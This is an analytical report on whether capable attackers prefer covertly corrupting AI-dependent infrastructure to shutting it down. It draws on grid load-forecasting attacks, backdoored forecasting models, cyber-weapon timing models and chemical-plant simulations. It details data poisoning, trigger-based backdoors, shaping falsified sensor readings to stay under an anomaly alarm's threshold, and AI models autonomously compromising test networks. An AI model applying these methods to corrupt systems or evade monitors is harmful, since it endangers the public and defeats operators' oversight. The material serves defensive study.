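# Integrity and availability attacks on AI-dependent infrastructure: which capable adversaries choose, and why

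## What integrity and availability attacks are, and what the claim says

Computer security specialists usually want information to have confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed it, and availability means that people can get it when they need it. US federal agencies take their definitions of these terms from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), published by NIST, the national standards body. This report covers attacks on integrity and availability. It examines the claim that the most capable attackers, mostly state services, would rather corrupt a system quietly than shut it down, and that the spread of AI through power grids, finance and logistics makes this preference more dangerous.

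An integrity attack makes a system use false data, altered code or an altered model while it keeps running. An availability attack stops people from using a system or its data, or slows the system until it is useless. Covert corruption is an integrity attack that the attacker means to keep unnoticed for as long as it works. Many integrity attacks are not covert, such as when a vandal replaces a company's home page for everyone to see.

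### A demand forecast, stopped or misled

A grid operator has to decide today which power stations will run tomorrow, because many generators take hours to start. The operator bases this decision on a demand forecast, which often comes from a model trained on past demand, weather and the calendar. Temperature matters a lot because people heat and cool buildings.

Suppose an attacker knocks the model offline. No forecast arrives, the staff notice, and they can fall back on last week's demand curve or their own judgement. The fallback is probably worse than the model, but the staff know they are using it. Now suppose the attacker leaves the model running but feeds it temperatures that are a few degrees off. The forecast arrives on time and looks normal, so the operator schedules the wrong power stations.

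Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, simulated the false-temperature attack on Swiss demand data. With unaltered weather data, their three neural networks missed actual demand by 1.5% to 1.7% on average. Changing the temperatures by at most 4°F raised the average error to between 9% and 13%, even though the simulated attacker did not know the models' parameters. Inflated forecasts made the operator pay to start generators it did not need. Deflated forecasts left too few generators running, which over 70 test days forced the operator to cut off some customers on 19 days under one version of the attack and on 22 under another.

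The simulated grid was crude, with seven generators and no limits on transmission lines, and Chen and colleagues expected tighter constraints on the generators to make the damage worse. They tested only false temperatures and did not report the damage from losing the model altogether. Any claim that attackers do better by misleading a system than by stopping it needs that comparison.

### Where an attacker can corrupt or stop the model

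A learned model is a middle step in a process that runs from old records to a control-room screen, and an attacker can interfere at every step.

| Point in the chain | Corrupting it | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Alter past demand records so that the model learns a wrong pattern | Delete or encrypt the records so that nobody can retrain the model |
| Model file | Change the model's parameters, or swap in a model with hidden behaviour | Erase the file or shut down the server that runs it |
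| Live inputs | Change the temperatures on their way from the weather service | Cut the connection to the weather service |
| Displayed output | Show staff a forecast that the model did not produce | Blank the screen or block the link to the control room |

The live inputs look like the easiest place to start an attack. Operators tend to guard the trained model, as Chen and colleagues point out, but they buy their weather data from outside. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting*, add that such data often travels without strong cryptographic proof of its origin. They also note that forecasting models increasingly run on cloud platforms, where an attacker may be able to query the model and learn how it responds without breaking into the utility's own network. If an attacker can falsify an outside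 feed, an attacker can usually block it too.

Tampering with the training data, known as data poisoning, takes longer to have an effect, but the effect lasts longer because the error stays in the model until someone retrains it on clean records. Simulations in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) associate inflated demand records with an attacker who wants to cause financial loss and deflated ones with an attacker who wants a blackout.

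A poisoned model can also carry a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, built backdoored models that forecast the output of small power sources such as solar panels, and tried them on three grid-operation tasks. The models behaved normally on clean inputs and gave damaging forecasts when the trigger appeared. An operator who checked such a model's accuracy on clean data before installing it would have found little to worry about. The experiments also showed that forecast error is a poor measure of harm, since the attack that distorts a forecast most is not necessarily the one that disrupts the grid most. (Machine-learning researchers sort these attacks more finely, by the stage at which they strike and what the attacker knows.)

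An attacker can falsify the display without interacting with the model, so staff may act on a false forecast even when the model's own forecast is good.

In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier lists much the same points and adds another, the feedback from a model's use back into the model. In the grid example, a deflated forecast might force the operator to cut customers off. The attacker could then corrupt the training data without having access to it, because the meters would record low demand and a model retrained on those readings could learn that demand really was low.

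### Clapper's forecast

The claim dates back at least to September 2015, when James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, gave written testimony to a House committee. In *Worldwide Cyber Threats*, Clapper (2015) wrote that public discussion had focused on spying, which harms confidentiality, and on denial of service and data deletion, which harm availability. He added that in future "we might also see more cyber operations" that change information to compromise its accuracy and reliability. Officials, executives and investors would make poor decisions, he warned, if they could not trust what they were reading.

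The same wording had appeared in the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment that February, which Schneier (2015) quoted in *Threats to Information Integrity*. Clapper's stated confidence varied, however. When he presented the February assessment aloud, he changed "might" to "probably" (Clapper, 2015). At the September hearing he said "I believe we'll see more", as shown in footage from Reuters' *Cyber threats to U.S. increasing in frequency and scale* (2015). The following February, in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, Clapper (2016) wrote that future operations "will almost certainly include an increased emphasis on changing or manipulating data". He added that wider use of AI and internet-connected devices, including in public utilities, would make the effects worse, and that false data had already helped to cause swings in the stock market because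 so much trading was automatic.

None of these statements says that capable attackers prefer integrity attacks. In the September testimony, Clapper put Russia and China among the states with highly sophisticated programmes, and Iran and North Korea among those with less skill "but possibly more disruptive intent". He did not conclude that more skilled attackers are subtler, and other parts of the testimony weigh against that conclusion. He described foreign actors gaining access to US critical infrastructure that they might quickly exploit "for disruption" if their intent turned hostile. He also cautioned that anyone falsifying financial data would have to get past existing checks, such as market monitoring and clearing, in which both sides' records of a trade have to match before it settles.

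The blog emptywheel, in *What If the Intelligence Community Is Looking for the Wrong Malicious Use* (2015), objected that Clapper's forecast came late because the United States and Israel had already done what he was predicting. Their Stuxnet program had made Iranian staff believe that uranium centrifuges were running normally while the machines spun out of control. This is a fair objection to the novelty of the idea. Stuxnet is also a clear case of a very capable attacker falsifying a display, years before the debate involved AI.

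In *Integrity and Availability Threats*, Schneier (2016) described both kinds of attack as "much more devastating" than data theft. Someone could feed driverless cars false information and make them crash, or stop every car from starting. By 2025 he was singling out integrity, writing in *The Age of Integrity* that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks and that integrity is the biggest security problem for anyone building such a system. In a talk that SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) covers, he argued that the industry had neglected integrity for far too long and that computers without it would produce "the wrong grid response".

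### Three claims in one

People who repeat the idea tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The frequency claim is that capable adversaries choose integrity attacks more often than availability attacks. The payoff claim is that they gain more from integrity attacks, whether they want damage, money, or time before anyone responds. The readiness claim is that defenders are worse prepared for false data than for outages.

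Clapper's forecast is closest to the frequency claim, but it concerns a trend and covers attackers of every kind. It would have been correct if integrity attacks had risen from one in a hundred attacks to three, even though availability attacks would still have been far more common. Schneier's remark that most attacks on AI are integrity attacks is also similar to the frequency claim, but it is more about the ways of attacking an AI system than about what any particular attacker chooses. His examples are stickers on road signs and malicious instructions hidden in text, which hardly require a state agency. His 2026 talk argues for the readiness claim.

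Any of the three claims can be true while another is false. A successful integrity attack could gain the attacker more than a successful availability attack, yet integrity attacks could still be rare because they are hard to carry out. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Manipulation* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that manipulating a complex system to useful effect would probably take special expertise and a long period of gathering information. Defenders might also be unready for integrity attacks because they seldom meet one. If so, evidence for the readiness claim would count slightly against the frequency claim. A defender's lack of readiness also doesn't give an attacker a motive by itself.

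### Where the two categories blur

Deletion is the simplest example of an attack that is hard to classify. Clapper's written testimony treats it as an availability attack. But when he answered questions at the same hearing, he described the "manipulation or deletion of data" as compromising integrity, according to emptywheel's transcript, though this may have been a slip. US law defines integrity as protection against improper "modification or destruction", so deletion would count as an integrity attack. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* lists more than twenty definitions, many of them nearly identical. Some cover destruction, some cover only alteration, and a few count a change only if it goes undetected. Two analysts could therefore classify the same list of incidents and reach opposite totals for the two kinds of attack without either making a mistake.

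False data can also cause an outage, so an attack on integrity can lead to a loss of availability. In the Swiss simulation, wrong temperatures caused customers to lose power. Chao and colleagues simulated the period after a blackout, when operators reconnect a network in stages and use forecasts to judge how much demand each stage can carry. On a standard test network, a few altered weather readings made some stages impossible to carry out, which could leave critical users without electricity.

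An outage can also hide a falsification. An attacker might alter a utility's backups and then wipe its servers, so that staff restore the altered records themselves. This is one reason why *Data Integrity*, a NIST project on recovering from such attacks, treats getting the data back as only part of the task. The organisation also has to be able to trust that the recovered data is accurate and complete.

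Attackers with other goals, such as theft, also falsify data and code. MITRE's entry cites FIN13, a criminal group that inserted fraudulent transactions resembling legitimate ones to steal money a little at a time. Clapper's 2016 assessment mentions intruders who changed the source code of a US network-equipment maker so that its default encryption could be broken. Both are integrity attacks, but the first was theft and the second looks like preparation for spying, so neither shows an attacker deciding that corrupting a service is better than stopping it. Schneier stretches the category further by counting the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed Windows machines around the world, as an integrity failure, although it was not an attack and its victims experienced an outage.

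A workable rule is to classify an attack by what it does to the system it strikes, and to record the consequences separately. If an attacker causes a blackout by feeding false temperatures to a forecasting model, that is an integrity attack on the model, and the blackout is recorded as its consequence. Deleting data counts as an availability attack because it stops people from using the data, but deleting selected entries so that the system carries on with a false record is an integrity attack.

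### What would show a preference

The best evidence that attackers prefer integrity or availability attacks comes from those who could have carried out either. An intruder in the utility's forecasting server who could both alter its inputs unnoticed and shut it down gives such evidence by choosing one. Most incidents don't provide it. A gang that encrypts a hospital's files may not know how to profit from falsifying a drug record. A thief who alters a bank balance had no other option, since crashing the bank's systems would not have moved the money.

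If only capable attackers can carry out covert corruption, nearly every case of it will involve a capable attacker, even if such attackers rarely use it and usually prefer to disrupt service. A better measure of their preference is how often they choose covert corruption when both it and an availability attack are feasible and would serve their goal. This is hard to estimate, partly because successful covert corruption leaves no incident to count.

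The test must allow for evidence against the claim as well as for it. If a state service spends months inside a power company, learns its equipment in detail and then cuts the power, that is as strong as evidence against a preference for integrity attacks as Stuxnet is for one. Unused access doesn't count either way. Satellite navigation is closer to a repeated experiment, because a military unit with the right transmitter can either jam the signal or fake it, and receivers across a whole region record which it did.

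## Theory: when hiding an attack pays

To break into a well-kept system, an attacker usually needs a flaw that the owner doesn't know about. Using the flaw may reveal it, and once the owner repairs it, the attacker has to find another. Attackers therefore have a reason to hide what they do, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of how strong that reason is.

### When to use a cyber weapon

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, imagined an attacker who holds one means of exploiting a target and decides each year whether to use it. They call it a "resource", because it could be a spying tool as well as a weapon. The attacker knows how much is at stake this year but knows only the odds for later years. The model uses these quantities:

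- **s**, the stakes: what the attacker gains by using the weapon this year.
- **T**, the threshold: the attacker uses the weapon whenever s is at least T.
- **G(T)**, the average gain when the attacker does use it, which is the average of all stakes at or above T. If the stakes are the roll of a die and the threshold is 5, G is 5.5.
- **S**, stealth: the chance that the weapon will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
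- **P**, persistence: the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker holds it back.
- **w**, the discount: what a gain of 1 next year is worth today.

The value of the weapon, V, is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV

The first term covers years when the attacker strikes, and the second covers years when the attacker waits. V appears on both sides because the weapon may survive either way and be worth something next year. Solving for it gives:

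V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

Striking is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the attacker should strike whenever s is at least w(P − S)V. This threshold is the expected loss from exposing the weapon by using it.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and w and P are both 0.9. A quiet weapon with S = 0.9 is no more likely to be lost in use than in storage, so the attacker should use it every year, however low the stakes. It is worth 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63. With a loud weapon, where S = 0.1, the attacker does best to wait until the stakes pass about 0.49, and the weapon is worth about 0.68. On average, the attacker gets ten uses from the quiet weapon before it stops working and about one from the loud weapon, though at higher stakes.

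Doubling the damage a loud weapon does in every situation would double its value, but it would have to do about 3.9 times as much damage to match the quiet weapon. That figure varies considerably with the assumptions. In the table below, w is 0.9 throughout, the loud weapon has S = 0.1, and the quiet weapon's stealth equals its persistence.

| Stakes each year | Persistence | Quiet weapon's value | Loud weapon's value | Ratio |
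|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.10 | 4.8 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 0.68 | 3.9 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, equally likely | 0.9 | 55.3 | 18.6 | 3.0 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 1.6 |

Concealment is most valuable to an attacker when the stakes stay constant. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who exploit stolen card numbers, for whom the stakes are about the same every year. In international affairs, they argue, a few events matter far more than the rest. An attacker whose weapon is easy to detect can wait for one of those events, which partly makes up for the weapon's lack of stealth. This argument implies that states have less reason to hide their attacks than thieves do, which is a problem for the view that states in particular prefer covert corruption.

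A state saving an obvious attack for later also appears inactive until it strikes. It may have gained access years earlier and done nothing visible with it, a practice known as pre-positioning. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low.

### What the model leaves out

Stealth in this model is the chance that a weapon can be used again after an attack, which differs slightly from the chance that the victim fails to notice. Axelrod and Iliev note that targets often discovered the Chinese army's spying, but it continued because many of them hadn't installed the available fixes. They also apply the model to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. The stealth of these attacks depends on whether the victim later adds enough capacity to withstand another flood. An availability attack that everyone notices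 can therefore have high stealth if the victim is slow to respond.

In the model, an attacker has a reason to choose an integrity attack only where false data is harder to notice than an outage, and where noticing the problem leads to a repair. Even then, an attacker with a very stealthy tool may prefer to use it for spying.

The values of 0.9 were plausible when the paper came out. The paper cites research in which attacks exploiting previously unknown software flaws lasted 312 days on average. Over three years, others independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers, which would put persistence close to 1.

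Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the model treats each year's stakes as unrelated to the last, whereas crises build up. They also object that it has no explicit term for what the attacker loses on discovery, such as the damage to US relations with Germany after Germans learned that the United States had allegedly tapped Angela Merkel's phone. Their own model adds a loss in every period after the victim finds out. When gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker's best choice in their model is to use the weapon immediately or never.

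Adding losses strengthens the case for concealment. In their formula, with constant gains and losses and w at 0.9, a weapon with S = 0.9 is worth using if the yearly loss after discovery is less than about 1.1 times the yearly gain. With S = 0.1, the loss has to stay below about 0.12 times the gain. The quieter attacker can therefore tolerate a loss about nine times as large. This assumes that the victim can identify and punish the attacker.

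### Other reasons to stay hidden

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) draws on studies of covert action to argue that secrecy lowers the risk of escalation and limits damage to a state's reputation. Intelligence specialists call an operation covert if it hides who acted, and clandestine if it hides that anything happened. Covert corruption, as defined earlier, is clandestine in their vocabulary. Deniability requires only hiding who acted. A state can wipe a company's computers and deny responsibility, so the wish for deniability favours covert corruption less than it may seem to. The advantage of hiding the act itself is that nobody starts looking for a culprit.

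An attacker can also save effort by letting the victim do the damage. Maschmeyer makes this point about hacking in general, since hackers work through systems the victim owns. An attacker who supplies false data works through the victim's decisions too. In the demand-forecast example, any resulting loss may look like an ordinary forecasting mistake.

Hiding an attack also delays repair. When attackers that Axelrod and Iliev identify as Iranian struck the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. If a hidden attack lasted the 312-day average, it would need to do only 1/78 as much damage per day to match a four-day attack. But that average covers all kinds of attacks, including ones that don't interfere with the victim's operations. An attack that keeps producing bad results gives staff more reason to investigate, and larger errors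 are more likely to set off alarms.

Hiding an attack also has disadvantages. In *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue that people have mistaken the ease of deception on the internet for ease of attack. An attacker who relies on deception has to show restraint against a complex target, because one slip can end the operation or bring retaliation. Defenders can also use deception, such as decoy systems and false files, so an attacker who spends a year studying a utility's network may spend part of that time studying decoys.

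Their argument explains why capable attackers might be cautious, but not why they might corrupt data. A cautious attacker could equally do nothing for years and then cause an outage.

### When an attacker wants to be noticed

If a state wants to force another government to change course, that government has to know it is being hurt and have some idea how to make it stop. Axelrod and Iliev describe a case that didn't involve computers. In September 2010, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, the metals that electronics makers depend on. Japan released the captain within three days.

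China never admitted that the cutoff was political, but the timing made it obvious. That also made the threat hard to repeat, because Japan, the United States and others began investing in supplies from elsewhere. The paper argues that China should have saved the cutoff for something more important. Its model supports that view, but it also shows that a coercer can't simply choose more stealth, because a cutoff that nobody noticed would not have freed anyone.

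Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran attacked Aramco to show people at home and abroad that it wasn't passive after the sabotage of its nuclear programme, which a quiet attack could not have done. They take mistakes in the code as a sign of haste.

Even a visible attack can fail as a signal, however. Maschmeyer notes that a useful signal needs a clear recipient and clear content, and that analysts disagreed about whom Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid were meant to impress. An attacker who stays deniable makes the message harder to read. This ambiguity weakens open disruption as a means of coercion, but covert corruption works even less well because it sends no message until someone finds it.

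Attackers also want to know whether an attack has worked. They can often confirm an outage from the news or by checking whether a server still responds. To confirm that a subtle falsification worked, they may have to keep watching the victim's records to see whether anyone acted on it, and each look risks detection. A military commander who needs an air-defence network out of action at a particular hour is therefore unlikely to rely on an attack that has only probably misled its operators.

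### Maschmeyer's trilemma and Healey's reply

Maschmeyer makes the most developed argument against expecting much from any of these attacks. He argues that an operation's speed, intensity and control trade off against one another. Speed is the time from starting work to producing an effect. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control is the attacker's hold over the target system and over the effects of manipulating it.

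Lennart Maschmeyer's "The Subversive Trilemma" argues that speed, intensity and control conflict in cyber operations because of the work hackers have to do. They must find flaws in a system that somebody else designed, exploit them and extend their access without being noticed, and then keep enough control to get the result they want. If they hurry, they learn less about the system and make more mistakes. If they go after more machines, or more sensitive ones, they are more likely to be discovered. Greater control takes more study or means accepting a smaller effect. Hackers can maximize at most two of the three at once, and combining high intensity with high control can take years, as it did with Stuxnet. Maschmeyer concludes that in most circumstances cyber operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to shift the balance of power.

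The theory covers both outages and falsification, so it doesn't directly favour either. But Maschmeyer writes in a shorter account, *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* (2022), that access has to stay hidden "at least until the effect is produced". An attacker who wants to crash a server can stop hiding once it crashes, but one who covertly corrupts data has to stay hidden for as long as the false data is meant to have an effect. Covert corruption also requires understanding the process well enough to make the result look normal. The trilemma should therefore constrain covert corruption more than disruption. It hardly applies to the crudest availability attacks, and Maschmeyer exempts denial of service and ransomware, though he considers them of little relevance to conflict between states.

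Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, accepted the trade-offs but thought the theory too narrow and too pessimistic. The trade-offs apply to a bank thief or a wartime bomber commander as much as to a state hacker, so finding them doesn't prove that an operation is subversive. Healey would add secrecy as a fourth quality that attackers trade against the rest. The Russian spies who got into thousands of organisations through SolarWinds software gave up speed for secrecy, while the Chinese group that Microsoft calls Hafnium broke into more than 30,000 email servers quickly, with little effort to hide.

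This addition is the most useful part of the reply for understanding what capable attackers prefer. If secrecy has drawbacks, attackers will maintain only as much as a task requires, and the Hafnium operation suggests that a state's hackers may settle for very little. Hafnium was an intelligence operation, so it is evidence about secrecy rather than about corrupting data. The disagreement is fairly small, because Maschmeyer had written two days earlier that secrecy varies by degree, while insisting that attackers need a minimum of it until the attack takes effect.

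Healey's other objections concern how much cyber operations can achieve. One break-in at a widely used supplier can open thousands of organisations to an attacker without a matching increase in effort. Many small incidents may together have a larger effect than a case-by-case study would find. States may also have held back because the stakes weren't high, and a government worried about its survival might take bigger risks. Healey imagines that Russia's SolarWinds access was still undiscovered in 2022, and that Russia rebooted every infected machine just after Vladimir Putin gave a speech warning the United States to back down. Such an attack would use secret access to produce an entirely public effect, so it wouldn't fit a simple division between stealthy and loud attackers.

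### Whether AI makes a target cheaper to learn

Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers map networks and control large operations, but he thought it would also improve defenders' detection, so the trilemma would probably still hold. Healey replied that new technology has often favoured attackers, and that only a small minority of defenders were likely to afford AI-driven protection.

AI has since become much better at breaking in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This network had stronger defences and no deliberately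 planted way in. AISI had needed five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Of these conditions, the lack of defenders matters most for covert corruption, because the test put no pressure on the models to stay hidden.

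The target was also an "enterprise network", according to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Taking one over shows that a model can gain access, but not that it can work out which false temperatures would mislead a particular grid operator or how a turbine would respond to a falsified reading. AISI has also tested models on industrial equipment, and a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AI's abilities therefore already extend past office networks, though AISI has said that its ranges from around that time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

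In the Axelrod–Iliev model, an attacker loses a lot by exposing a weapon because it cannot be replaced. If a new way in costs a few hundred dollars, the attacker loses little by exposing the old one, and overt attacks become more attractive. Making it easier to learn how a plant or market works would have the opposite effect, because it would remove one of the main obstacles to covert corruption.

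AI could also shorten the life of weapons that attackers hold in reserve. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching for unknown flaws would lower persistence, because someone else would be more likely to find the same flaw and sell it to a potential target before the attacker used it. Attackers would then strike sooner and for smaller stakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an idea of how fast AI is improving at this kind of search. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39% of the time on the hard challenges in a test that includes finding unknown flaws in real systems, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category.

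In the worked example, cutting persistence from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the loud weapon's threshold from 0.49 to 0.21 and the quiet weapon's advantage from 3.9 times to 1.6 times (last row of the table). AI's measured progress so far is mostly in gaining access and finding flaws, and in this model both weaken the case for hiding. This contradicts the common assumption that AI will make covert corruption more attractive to attackers, although an AI system that could study a target's operations for months without detection would strengthen the case for hiding.

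### What to expect from real attackers

If these arguments are right, capable attackers should use covert corruption mainly in long peacetime campaigns, when they have time to learn the target, want to avoid retaliation, and gain from many small losses that nobody traces to them. The clearest cases should involve narrow targets and years of preparation. In a crisis or a war, the same attackers should turn to open disruption, because they are short of time, the stakes justify losing the weapon, and they often need an effect that they can see or that the other side can't ignore. Maschmeyer likewise considers cyber operations better suited to slow erosion than to urgent crises.

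The prediction would be in doubt if states that had months of peacetime access to a target, and faced no urgent crisis, mostly used that access to cause outages. Frequent wartime use of covert corruption against targets that took long study would also count against it.

False signals that require no break-in are a partial exception. A unit that fakes satellite-navigation signals doesn't have to spend months inside a network, so the trilemma gives it much less reason to avoid deception in wartime. The choice between jamming and faking should then depend more on whether the unit wants receivers to stop working or to give wrong readings.

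## Simulated control systems: false readings compared with missing ones

Attackers inside a factory or a power grid also have to choose between blocking a signal and faking it. Both run on control systems, computers that read sensors and drive valves, breakers or motors to keep a physical process on target. Researchers use simulations to compare the damage from blocked and falsified sensor readings, because they can't run these attacks on a working chemical plant. In simulation, they can also keep the plant and the attacker's access the same for both attacks. Their results bear mostly on the payoff claim, that integrity attacks are worth more to the attacker.

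### A reactor with a pressure limit

In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) made the most direct comparison. They simulated a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem that control engineers adapted from a real chemical plant. Feed valves let two gases into a vessel, where they react to form a liquid, and a purge valve lets unused gas out. The pressure normally stays near 2,700 kPa, about 27 times atmospheric pressure. Above 3,000 kPa, the equipment could break or explode. Purging gas wastes raw material, so the plant runs most cheaply when the pressure is close to the limit.

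The controller, the computer that sets the valves, relies on three sensors that measure product flow, pressure, and the share of one ingredient in the purged gas. The simulated attacker falsified one sensor's readings at a time and tried to push the real pressure past 3,000 kPa.

Cárdenas and colleagues blocked sensor readings from reaching the controller in 20 simulated runs of 20 hours each. The controller kept using the last reading it had received, and the pressure never went above 2,900 kPa. They then made the pressure sensor report its lowest possible value. The controller shut the purge valve to raise the pressure, and the real pressure passed 3,000 kPa after 18.6 hours. False readings from the other two sensors never made the plant unsafe, even at the most extreme values those sensors could report.

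Cárdenas and colleagues advise the operator of such a plant to defend against integrity attacks before availability attacks, and to protect the pressure sensor if the budget covers only one sensor. The choice of sensor mattered as much as the type of attack, since falsifying either of the others achieved nothing.

The successful attack was also easy to notice. A gauge that drops suddenly from 2,700 kPa to zero would worry anyone who looked at it, and Cárdenas and colleagues note that staff might have time to step in during such a slow rise in pressure. The result therefore supports integrity attacks over availability attacks, but it provides little evidence about covert corruption.

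An earlier simulation of the same reactor helps explain why the false pressure reading did so much harm. In *Understanding the physical and economic consequences of attacks on control systems*, Huang, Cárdenas and colleagues (2009) forced the purge valve shut and left the sensors alone. The pressure rose only to about 2,900 kPa, because the controller still received true readings and cut the feed of raw materials to compensate. Falsifying the pressure reading shut the same valve but also removed the controller's reason to cut the feed, so the attacker did not have to overcome that safeguard separately.

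Huang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of attack. Neither cutting off the pressure readings nor understating the flow of product did much by itself. When they did both, the controller increased the feed to make up for the apparent shortfall in production, with no current pressure reading to show the danger, and the pressure passed 3,000 kPa fairly quickly. An attacker with access to both sensors may therefore do best by falsifying the flow readings and cutting off the pressure readings.

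### When an old reading is a false one

The interruptions in the 2011 simulations may have been harmless because they started while the plant was running steadily. The controller's last reading was therefore close to normal, and acting on it for 20 hours kept the plant close to normal too.

Suppose a controller keeps a water tank half full, and the link to its level sensor fails while the level is low. The controller keeps using the last reading and adds water long after the tank has filled, so it is acting on a false level even though nobody sent it a false message.

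Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, tested this idea on a fuller model of the Tennessee Eastman plant, with 41 measurements and a varying feed to disturb it. Their simulated attacker could watch a sensor and decide when to block it. With the best possible timing, which the researchers worked out in hindsight, blocking the most sensitive sensor made the plant unsafe in under an hour, while blocking the least sensitive took more than 20 hours. Blocking either of two other sensors never made it unsafe. A real attacker would usually do worse, because it cannot know in advance whether a sensor will later show a more extreme value.

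An availability attack can therefore endanger a plant, despite the 20 harmless runs in the earlier paper. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Krotofil and colleagues found the plant harder to upset when it was running steadily, which is how Cárdenas and colleagues had tested it.

Krotofil and colleagues say that a loss of data is easy to detect, which gives the attacker a reason to cause damage quickly. But they also describe laboratory tests of industrial equipment in which old readings stayed in a system indefinitely, sometimes without the equipment ever reporting the sensor as offline. On equipment like that, a missing reading can be as hard to notice as a false one.

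The paper also gives a reason why an attacker might block readings without preferring that to falsifying them. Some sensor messages carry a cryptographic check that an attacker can't forge without the key, so blocking is the obvious alternative. An investigator would learn something about the plant's defences from such an attack, but very little about the attacker's preference.

### An alarm that adds up small errors

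A plant under attack behaves differently from what its false readings suggest, and engineers can look for the difference. They build a model of the plant that predicts each reading from the commands the controller has sent. The gap between the reading and the prediction is the residual. An alarm that checks one residual at a time misses an attacker who keeps every false reading close to its prediction, so Cárdenas and colleagues used an alarm that keeps a running total:

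S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + |r(k)| − b)

Here r(k) is the residual at step k, S is the running total, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The alarm fires when S exceeds a threshold, τ. In normal operation the residuals average slightly less than b, so S tends to fall back to zero. An operator could use the same alarm on any input that a model can predict, including the temperatures used in a demand forecast.

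For the pressure sensor, Cárdenas and colleagues set b at 4.1 kPa, the average residual over 10,000 runs without an attack, rounded up. A higher threshold τ reduces false alarms but delays real ones. They set τ at 10,000, which produced no false alarms in 1,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each.

This alarm setting was strict enough to catch crude attacks. When the pressure sensor reported half the true pressure and no alarm was running, the plant became unsafe after about 13 hours. When the alarm was running, it went off after about 40 minutes, the controller switched from the sensor's readings to the model's predictions, and the plant stayed safe.

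Now suppose that an attacker knows how the alarm works and wants to stay hidden for n steps. If the attacker shifts every reading by the same amount, c, the total grows by c − b at each step and reaches n(c − b) at the end. To keep it from exceeding τ, the shift can be at most:

c = τ/n + b

The attacker can shift the reading by 14.1 kPa over 1,000 steps and by 5.1 kPa over 10,000 steps. The plant normally runs 300 kPa below its limit, so neither shift comes close to making it unsafe.

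Larger shifts would not help an attacker in more of a hurry, because the reactor responds so slowly that the alarm would go off before the plant became unsafe. A shift of 300 kPa would set off the alarm after about 34 steps. Judging by how fast the alarm caught the halved reading, a step lasts roughly a tenth of an hour, so the alarm would go off after three to four hours. Even much larger falsifications needed 13 to 19 hours to make the plant unsafe.

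Cárdenas and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the model, the alarm settings and the controller's commands, and who aimed to stay hidden for 20 hours. The most effective approach was to start with small changes and save the largest for the end. Even so, an attacker who controlled all three sensors failed to make the plant unsafe in 20 runs. The alarm missed these attacks, but staying hidden also kept the attackers from doing damage that mattered for safety.

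That result depends on the threshold. In a short attack, doubling τ almost doubles the shift an attacker can hide. A plant whose behaviour is harder to predict would need a higher τ and b to avoid constant false alarms. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) propose choosing thresholds that prevent undetected safety breaches while minimising false alarms.

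False alarms did little harm in the simulated reactor. When Cárdenas and colleagues cut the alarm thresholds to a tenth of their original values, the pressure alarm went off 106 times in 1,000 runs without an attack. The controller switched to the model's predictions each time, and the pressure never rose above 2,794 kPa. The operator of such a plant could therefore set a stricter alarm, which would further limit what an attacker could do without being detected.

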